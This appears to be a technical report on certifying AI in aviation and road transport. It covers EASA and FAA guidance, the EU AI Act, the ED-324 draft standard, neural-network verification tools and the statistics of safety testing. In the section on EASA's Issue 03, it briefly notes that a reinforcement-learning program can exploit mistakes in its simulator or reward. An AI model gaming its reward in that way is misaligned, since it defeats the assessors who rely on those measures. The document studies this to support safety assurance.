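| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorts recorded flight data |
| 1 | Helps a person to take in information, decide or act | Marks the runway on the pilot's display |
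| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers the approach while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands a cargo aircraft with no pilot |

EASA scales its demands by the severity of a failure as well as by the AI level, because the AI level, unlike an integrity level, does not measure danger. Even a level 1 display can contribute to a crash if it marks the wrong strip of tarmac and the pilot believes it.

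EASA published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft for public comment. The draft covers levels 1 and 2, and systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists its areas of focus as AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to EASA's terms of reference, the technical content comes from Issue 02 of the concept paper, and the work has three objectives: to respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, to let companies deploy AI in the fields of aviation named in the Act, and to let them deploy it in other fields, such as aerodromes.

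EASA's first notice describes a general framework, which a second notice is to write into the rules for aircraft, air traffic management and other fields. EASA extended the three-month comment period on the first notice by a month, to 10 March. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave 2026 as the date for the second notice, but it had not appeared by September 2026, when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* found that EASA had still not answered the comments on the first. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from the agency, puts the end of this phase of work in 2027, a date that now looks hard to meet. Until the second notice becomes law, EASA has to agree with applicants how to treat machine learning in each project.

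Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. On 3 June 2026 the agency published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds level 3 systems, symbolic AI (which works from rules and facts that people write down) and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards). Reinforcement learning does not fit the W-shaped process well, because the program usually generates its own training data by acting in a simulator and there may be no labelled data set to check. An assessor would have to examine the simulator and the reward instead, since a program can exploit a mistake in either.

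### How the EU AI Act reaches transport

The EU AI Act of 2024 is a general law that sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Safety components of many regulated products count as high-risk. But the Act lists aircraft, trains, road vehicles and marine equipment separately, in Section B of Annex I, and most of its provisions do not apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under the laws for each kind of transport. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

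The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements because standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Commission's duty to take the requirements into account in new transport rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in road traffic management |
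| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, with only limited direct effect on products in Section B |

Vehicles are in Section B, so their makers will mainly meet the requirements through vehicle law, once the Commission amends it. According to the regulation's preamble, this should happen "in due course". The Commission has a deadline of 2 August 2028 for machinery but none for aircraft, trains or cars. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), from a European transport association, nevertheless gives vehicle safety components as an example of what the August 2028 obligations will cover.

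The 2026 regulation extended the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the EU's basic aviation law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as a narrow technical correction, and it leaves EASA's authority and procedures intact. Its one practical effect is that the duty now covers the articles on aerodromes, which EASA had treated as an extra field beyond those the Act required.

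A change to the definition of a safety component may matter more. An AI system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the preamble excludes systems that only assist users, add convenience or optimise performance. Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser would probably fall outside the definition if its purpose is to save fuel. The weakness is that the provider states the purpose, so a runway display sold as a convenience could fall outside the definition even though pilots may come to depend on it. EASA's ordinary safety assessment would still apply to the display.

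### The draft industry standard

EASA's documents describe what an applicant should achieve, and the industry standard ED-324, which SAE International publishes as ARP6983, is intended to describe how to achieve it. The standard's first edition covers only models that are trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) and frozen before use. Because a frozen model does not change in service, its test evidence stays valid as long as its operating conditions stay the same.

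The draft treats the model and the processing immediately before and after it as one unit, called a machine learning constituent. Developers take this unit through requirements, data management, training and verification, much as in the W-shaped process. They then write a model description, an exact account of the network's structure, weights and calculations, from which programmers write the code for the aircraft. This solves part of the traceability problem, because a programmer can trace each line of code to the model description and a tester can check that the code reproduces the model exactly or within a stated tolerance. DO-178C applies as usual from the model description onward. The earlier steps remain difficult because nobody can trace a weight to a requirement such as finding a runway, so only data and tests connect the model with its purpose.

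The standard is still a draft. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification* reported that the committee sent Draft 7 out for comment in August 2025. In mid-2025 EUROCAE's target was 31 December 2025, but its *Artificial Intelligence* page now gives 31 December 2026 and lists another committee meeting for 7 December. The title has also become more modest, changing from a "process standard" for products implementing AI in the 2025 draft to "considerations" for systems implemented with machine learning.

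Companies that adopt the standard on publication will not yet have its companion documents. EUROCAE plans to publish the supporting information, the use cases and a study of reinforcement learning in June 2027. EASA and the FAA must also each decide whether to recognise the standard, so publication alone will not make it an accepted route to approval.

### The American approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) relies on existing aviation law, industry standards and agreements on individual projects. It proposes starting with low-risk uses and extending approval as experience grows. No law comparable to the EU AI Act requires the FAA to write a general framework for AI.

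The FAA's roadmap separates learned AI, which no longer changes once it is in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. The FAA expects to assure learned AI at the design stage, roughly as it assures other equipment, while learning AI would need continuing checks in operation. EASA mainly classifies AI by the role of the human user. A learned network that lands an aircraft without a pilot therefore belongs to EASA's most advanced level but to the FAA's simpler category.

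EASA and the FAA also describe AI differently. EASA writes of "human-AI teaming", while the FAA warns against treating AI as if it were a person. The FAA regards AI as a tool and holds that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. This difference is partly a matter of vocabulary, but it also affects the evidence an applicant needs. EASA's guidance includes objectives for how a level 2 system and its user share a task, while under the FAA's approach the question is still whether the pilot can operate the equipment safely.

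The gap between EASA and the FAA is narrower than it appears from their documents. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA was in the group that helped develop EASA's notice. Both agencies also take part in the work on ED-324. A manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets has good reason to hope they will recognise the same standard. European applicants get fuller guidance on what EASA wants, but also a longer list of objectives. American applicants have more room to negotiate, but they may not learn what the FAA will accept until they have a project to discuss.

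### Whether good process makes a safe product

Critics of safety standards have long objected that records of good practice do not show that the resulting product is safe. Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly of the University of York argued in 2006 that it is hard to justify a link between the techniques a standard prescribes and the failure rate of the finished system. The objection is stronger for machine learning. Reviewers of conventional code can find the line that contradicts a requirement, but they can learn from training records only whether the team followed its plan, and a careful team with a good plan can still produce a detector that fails in low sun.

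In their work on the PYCASX collision-avoidance system, Werner and colleagues' method met most of the EASA requirements they considered, although they had not trained a network on the new domain. That was reasonable for a study of how to define a domain, but it means that a developer can comply with much of the process before there is any product to measure.

Defenders of learning assurance can reply that much of the W-shaped process does measure the product, first on the workstation and then on the aircraft's hardware. The process records also make those measurements believable. Suppose two companies each report that their detector is right on 99% of test images. One split its images into training and test sets at random and tested 40 versions on the same test set, while the other split them by airport and tested once. The second result is more trustworthy, but a reviewer would need the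 records to know that.

This reply is convincing, but it supports process evidence only as a reason to believe a measurement, not as a substitute for one that falls short. In the runway example, 25 independent landings would leave a margin of 24 percentage points even if the process were faultless. Under DO-178C, authorities are also expected to accept strict development where they cannot measure a failure rate, but airlines have used software developed under it and its predecessors, the first of which dates from 1982, for decades. Learning assurance has no comparable record. Many systems will have to be approved, and their failures published, before anyone can check whether the developers who followed it most closely built safer ones.

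## What mathematical proof can establish about a neural network

Test results describe only the inputs that testers tried, and in the runway example 25 landings left a wide margin of doubt about all the others. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, including the ones nobody tried. Given a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of safe outputs Y, the task is to show that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Tools usually search for a counterexample, an x in X whose output falls outside Y. Finding one disproves the property and showing that none exists proves it, but tools often run out of time before doing either.

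A very small network is enough to show how the methods work. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Many networks apply it in every neuron. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. A person may notice that y is the distance between a and b, so it cannot exceed 1, but a tool needs a method that also works with thousands of neurons.

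### Constraint solving

Each ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, giving zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can check whether any input breaks the property. But 300 ReLUs have 2^300 combinations of states, about 10^90, which is too many to check one by one.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. They showed that a network can encode any instance of 3-SAT, a logic puzzle known to be hard, by using ReLUs to represent its clauses. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, for example, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

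The Reluplex algorithm avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs by delaying the choice between the two states. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent with the ReLU function. The simplex method finds values that satisfy the linear equations, then Reluplex picks a ReLU whose two variables are inconsistent and corrects one of them. This may push another variable outside its limits, which requires another correction. Reluplex splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after it has repaired the same ReLU five times. It also keeps tightening the limits on every variable, which often determines a ReLU's state without a split.

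In the small example, Reluplex would look for values of a and b that make y greater than 1.5. Neither ReLU can output more than 1, so each must output more than 0.5. Both must therefore be active, and a − b and b − a must both be above 0.5. That is impossible because they add up to zero, and this contradiction proves the property.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about networks with 300 ReLUs, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the best of the other solvers answered three. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

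### Bounds and branching

Interval bound propagation needs much less computation. It starts from the range of each input and calculates the range of every neuron in turn. In the example, a − b lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the other term, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5, because the method does not account for both terms depending on the same inputs. The first term reaches 1 only when a is 1 and b is 0, and then the second term is zero.

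Linear bound propagation keeps that connection by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. So the first term is at most (a − b + 1)/2 and the second at most (b − a + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels a and b, leaving y at most 1, which proves the property. The inputs do not usually cancel so neatly. If the second term were ReLU(a + b − 1), the same method would give a bound of a + ½, which reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is still 1.

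Branch and bound deals with the looseness by dividing the problem into cases and calculating new bounds in each. In the original example, the tool splits on the sign of a − b. If a is at least b, the second ReLU is zero and y equals a − b, which is at most 1. If a is less than b, the first ReLU is zero and y equals b − a, which is also at most 1. Both cases satisfy the property, so even plain intervals now prove it. The altered example needs splits on both ReLUs, and y is at most 1 in all four cases. A tool drops each case it proves and splits the rest further, so the work can grow very quickly on a hard property.

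The strongest current tools combine linear bounds with branching and run on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the bounding lines to make the final bound as tight as possible and includes the condition that defines each split when it computes the bounds.

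### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its developers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table, an approach also used in the PYCASX system. They trained 45 networks, one for each combination of one of five possible previous advisories and one of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

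Each one has 300 ReLUs and receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advisory with the lowest score wins. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these left the points in between unchecked. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties:

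| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never ranks worst | 36 | Proved on 1, refuted on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved on all | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | Proved on all | 3 hours |
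| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
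| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

The runs that produced an answer took about ten days in total. The two refuted properties failed for different reasons. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour behind the 35 failures of property 2 was acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rank "clear" last even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault, an input for which the network's output differed from the table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

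Some of the proofs establish less than they seem to. Property 3 covers distances of up to 1,800 feet and closing speeds of at least 1,940 feet per second, so the aircraft are less than a second from collision. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move the aircraft only about 7 metres sideways in that time. The property also requires only that the advice is not "clear", so a turn in the wrong direction would satisfy it.

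Such proofs have become much faster. In the 2026 competition, which allowed 116 seconds per query, three tools settled all 186 queries about these networks. One of them, PyRAT, proved property 1 on all 45 networks in less than three seconds each. Reluplex had taken an average of nearly three hours on each of the 41 networks for which it could prove the property. Part of the gain comes from better hardware, since the newer tools use graphics processors.

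### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

None of the ten properties covers whether the aircraft will avoid each other. That depends on a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the positions the network uses to choose the next one. Katz and colleagues left this question to future work.

In 2019, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, two of the Reluplex researchers, proposed a method that divides the possible positions and speeds into small cells, uses verification tools to find which advisories a network could give in each cell, and calculates every cell the aircraft could reach next. For networks modelled on ACAS X, they could prove that no encounter ended in a collision as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

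In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran found encounters in which the original prototype's networks steered the aircraft into a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every instruction immediately, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They found these encounters by working backwards from collisions to the situations that lead to them. Researchers had been proving properties of the same networks for five years. The result concerns an early prototype and not the table-based system, but it is the clearest evidence that a system can be unsafe even when the proofs about its single outputs are correct.

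As a possible remedy, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed in 2021 using the networks only where they can be proved to agree with the original table, and keeping part of the table as a fallback for other regions.

Research on whole loops now has its own annual competition, which Sasaki (2026) describes as complementary to VNN-COMP, but it attracted only four tools in 2026. Combining a proof about a network with a proof about the aircraft around it is also awkward in practice. Both can be written in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of an argument, but Daggitt (2026) reports that just writing the network in one can crash it.

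### What the tools could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP gives every tool the same queries, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 16 sets of queries in the main track. The competition grew to eleven teams and 24 sets in 2026, when α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track queries, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

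"Solved" includes refuted. Of the winner's 3,164 answers, 1,182 were counterexamples. These are its results on some of the sets, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

| What the networks do | Parameters per network | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers, ten kinds of object | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
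| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is about 10,000 times larger than an ACAS Xu network, but some of its queries allow only a single pixel to change, which makes X very small. The vision transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to bound closely with straight lines than a ReLU is. The people who set those queries also removed the ones that a simple method could prove, so the 61.5% covers only the hard cases.

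Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. This may be a real advance, but the result cannot establish that, because the query set's designers had also removed nearly every image with a known counterexample. A faulty tool that always answered "proved" would score 100% too.

The traffic-sign result is discouraging for using such networks in cars. The winner found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any of them. The network in another set, from Collins Aerospace, takes 1.2 million input values, as many as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. Four tools refuted all six of its properties.

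Researchers have also begun to prove properties of runway detectors. A detector draws a box around the runway, so a proof has to show that the box stays in roughly the right place. The usual measure is the area the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. In 2024 Noémie Cohen, Mélanie Ducoffe and colleagues published a way to turn interval bounds on the box's edges into a guaranteed minimum for this measure, and tested it on images of landing approaches. For example, if the true box is 50 pixels wide and 40 high, and the bounds keep every predicted edge within 2 pixels of the true one, the measure cannot fall below about 0.83. Each guarantee covers one image and small changes to it.

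### Nobody can write "pedestrian" in pixels

Engineers could write the ACAS Xu properties because the inputs are physical quantities, so a condition such as "intruder closer than 1,800 feet" is a simple inequality. A camera image is a list of brightness values, and nobody can write a formula that is true exactly when those values show a pedestrian. Verification tools, however fast, therefore have no usable definition of the set X of all images that contain a pedestrian.

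Researchers mostly prove local robustness instead. A network is locally robust at an image x, with radius δ, if it gives the same answer for every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most δ. Such a proof is useful against an enemy who designs disturbances, because it covers coordinated shifts that random testing misses. In the weighted-sum detector described earlier, tiny coordinated shifts moved the total by 5, while random noise of the same size hardly moved it. Interval bounds find that worst case exactly, so they can prove that no such shift will change the decision on any image whose score is more than 5 from the threshold.

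A proof of robustness shows that a network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly, not that the answer is correct. A network that answers "runway" to every image is perfectly robust, and a network that misses a pedestrian can be provably robust in missing that pedestrian. The input regions these proofs cover are also very small. The transformer queries let each pixel change by up to 1/255, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file, and a passing cloud changes pixels far more than that. Another VNN-COMP set covers camera movement, but its typical movements are 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. By comparison, an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second moves 7 metres between images taken a tenth of a second apart.

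Robustness is harder to prove over larger regions. At one input to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove robustness within a radius of 0.01 and about four hours within a radius of 0.1. Developers can train a network to make such proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs. Ladner and colleagues list a network that was right on 83.5% of the same set, and both right and provably robust on 66.0%, when each pixel could change by 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The 66.0% figure is a test result, so it still depends on a fair sample of images.

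Defenders of formal methods can reply that a property need not capture the whole task to be useful. The Collins Aerospace networks in the table estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and some of their properties are monotonic, meaning that the estimate must not rise as the measurements of wear get worse. This requirement follows from physics, so a violation would reveal a fault whatever the correct estimate is. EASA and Collins published a joint report in 2023 on using formal methods in this way for learning assurance.

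A more ambitious approach is to replace the pixels with a few numbers as inputs. For the taxiing aircraft, researchers trained a second network to generate camera images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two that stand for other variation in the scene. They then joined the generator to the controller and treated the pair as a single network. The input set X becomes a range of positions and headings, and a requirement such as "steer back towards the centre line" becomes a formula. The queries in the competition checked a narrower property, that the controller stays close to a simpler approximation of itself. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not cover a wet taxiway at sunset if the generator never learned to produce one. Only testing can show how closely the generated images match real ones.

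Even when a property can be written down, a network may be trained on one version of it and later verified against another. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes training and verification as parallel processes, where only verification has a formal language for stating properties.

### Rounding and faulty tools

Most proofs treat a network as a function of exact numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, because it cannot store 100,000,001, and equals 1 if it does the subtraction first. A network adds up thousands of products in each layer, and different chips add them in different orders, so their results can differ. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to defeat a verifier. It had declared that small changes to certain images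 could not alter a network's answer, and they found small changes that did when the network ran on a real computer.

Verification tools also make rounding errors. Reluplex checks its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restores its equations if the error exceeds one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. The VNN-COMP organisers had to write a special rule for supposed counterexamples that come within 0.0001 of breaking a property, because rounding can determine whether they break it. Programming errors also cause incorrect results. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner. Those totals include counterexamples that failed the organisers' check, which waste an engineer's time but are less dangerous than a false proof.

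Engineers can deal with much of the rounding by leaving a margin. In the small example, y had to stay below 1.5 and the proof gave an upper bound of 1, so rounding errors totalling less than 0.5 would not matter. PyRAT is designed to allow for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. A more direct approach is to verify the program instead of the mathematics. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 samples of network code in C, with known correct answers, for testing tools that attempt this.

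To guard against faults in the verifier itself, it can write out its proof for a much simpler program to check. For linear constraints, the proof can be a list of multipliers, one for each inequality. Multiplying each inequality by its number and adding the results gives an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 1. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker and proved it correct in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Certification authorities could then rely on the checker without trusting the verifier. The VNN-COMP organisers want to require proofs of this kind eventually. However, such a checker confirms a proof about exact numbers, so the rounding on the aircraft's chip still needs a separate argument.

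A proof also applies to only one set of weights. If the developer proves a property of the trained model and then stores its weights in 8 bits for the aircraft, the proof no longer covers the model that flies. Bello and colleagues note that any change to a frozen network reopens its entire qualification. Repeating the proofs now takes minutes for a network the size of ACAS Xu's. The developer could instead try to prove that the outputs of the original and 8-bit versions never differ by more than a set amount. The competition's original language for properties could not express such a comparison, but the version released in 2026 can.

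## How much testing and simulation can show

Nobody can define "pedestrian" with a formula, so developers have to test how often a detector finds real pedestrians. Tests can also cover what a proof about a neural network leaves out, such as the camera, the brakes and the other traffic. But rare failures take a very long time to appear in tests.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each hour of use, independently of every other hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, testers make n large enough that a system failing at rate p would get through the test only 5% of the time:

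(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The unit can also be miles, or encounters with an obstacle. These are the results for some common targets:

| Target | Failure-free test needed | One system running nonstop | 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1: 1 failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 34 years | 4 months |
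| US road deaths: 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 1,250 years | 12.5 years |
| SIL 4: 1 failure in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 34,000 years | 340 years |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure: 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

The road figures follow *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report that used the 2013 US fatality rate and an average speed of 25 miles per hour.

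A good system can easily fail such a test. One that fails half as often as the target allows has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. If testers accept one failure, the test lengthens from 3/p to about 4.7/p. Measuring the failure rate takes far longer than showing it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the true fatality rate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for 100 cars.

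In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, Derek Jones, a software researcher, called the 400-year figure "just silly" because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked what can justify allowing mass operation in the first place. Waymo's driverless cars have now covered a distance comparable to the 275 million miles, but mostly in commercial service. Jones is right that a large fleet produces evidence quickly, but passengers and other road users bear the risk while it does.

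Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

The two NASA researchers also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults testers have already found and fixed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take hundreds of thousands of years. Testers find the frequent faults first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

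Testing is still useful for critical systems despite these results. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability. A test can expose a system that is a thousand times worse than its target.

### What prior evidence adds

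The 3/p rule uses failure-free operation as the only evidence. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that without useful prior knowledge, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours after the first 1,000 is only 50:50. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers would first have to observe a billion.

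A strong prior can shorten the test considerably. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a developer who is 90% confident, before any road test, that its cars' fatality rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The developer wants to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which they take the one statement the developer can defend and assume the worst about everything else. The worst case here is that the remaining 10% of the probability falls on cars only slightly more dangerous than human drivers, because those are the hardest unacceptable cars to detect by driving.

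The prior odds in the developer's favour are therefore 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test must multiply the odds by 2.1. Cars that meet the goal would drive 69 million miles without a death about 99% of the time, and cars as dangerous as human drivers would do so 47% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is the required 2.1, so 69 million miles are enough instead of 275 million. A developer who starts with 10% confidence must multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

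The reduction in mileage comes entirely from the 90%, which is a bold claim to make about a car before it has been on the road. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the claim could rest on simulation and on a simple safety subsystem, without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional means. An assessor should examine that evidence at least as closely as the mileage. The method also cannot support any claim stronger than the developer's original goal, however far the cars drive. It sometimes requires more miles than RAND's method. To show a fatality rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion for RAND's.

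Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that conclusions from coarse data can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the data conservatively. They studied a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. If its log records four failures but not their type, they could be four needless interventions or four missed dangers.

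They also point out that successive decisions are at best approximately independent. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour, but if it spends that hour behind the same lorry on a dry motorway, those decisions amount to far fewer than 36,000 independent tests. The runway images from a single landing had the same problem.

### Choosing the scenarios

Most hours of ordinary operation contain nothing dangerous, so testers can save time by staging the dangerous moments. In the earlier train example, SIL 1 allows the detector to miss one person in 100. Testers can check this with 299 staged encounters instead of 300,000 hours of running, provided the detector finds the person every time and the encounters have the same mix of light, weather, clothing and distance as real ones.

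Road-vehicle testers organise such encounters in scenario catalogues. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests modelled on the human driving test. One scenario is a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane ahead. The gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds define each case, and the researchers grade it by how hard the automated car must brake to avoid a collision.

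If another car cuts in 10 metres ahead while travelling 10 m/s slower, the automated car must brake at 5 m/s² to avoid a collision, even if it reacts instantly. That is hard but possible. At 15 m/s slower, it would need 11 m/s², which is more than most tyres can provide on a dry road, so that case cannot test the driving software. Liu and colleagues leave out impossible and trivial cases, and spread their tests over low, medium and high risk.

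They then calculate how confident a tester can be that the car has the skill. The calculation assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and in the cut-in example they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed test to zero. This is a strong assumption for a neural network, whose output can change abruptly after a tiny change in its input. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* attributes the difficulty of comprehensive testing partly to the lack of a theory for judging what happens between test points.

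A scenario catalogue also measures coverage rather than risk. A car that passes 990 of 1,000 scenarios may crash often or almost never, depending on how often the other ten occur. A catalogue of unusual events can also leave out ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so they may not be more dangerous per mile, but a test programme that skips them would miss most crashes.

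### Importance sampling

To estimate how often a system fails, testers need to know how often each situation occurs. Importance sampling lets them simulate dangerous situations more often than they really happen and correct for it afterwards. If P(x) is the real probability of a situation x and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate over n simulated journeys is:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all the journeys that end in a crash

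Suppose a sudden cut-in happens on one journey in 10,000, and the car crashes in one cut-in out of 100 and never otherwise. The true rate is then one crash per million journeys, and estimating it to within about 20% by plain simulation would take around 100 million journeys. If the testers put a cut-in into half of the journeys instead, they need only 20,000, which is 5,000 times fewer. About 10,000 of these include a cut-in, and about 100 end in a crash. To correct for the added cut-ins, the testers count each crash as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, which gives a total of 0.02. Dividing by 20,000 gives a rate of one in a million.

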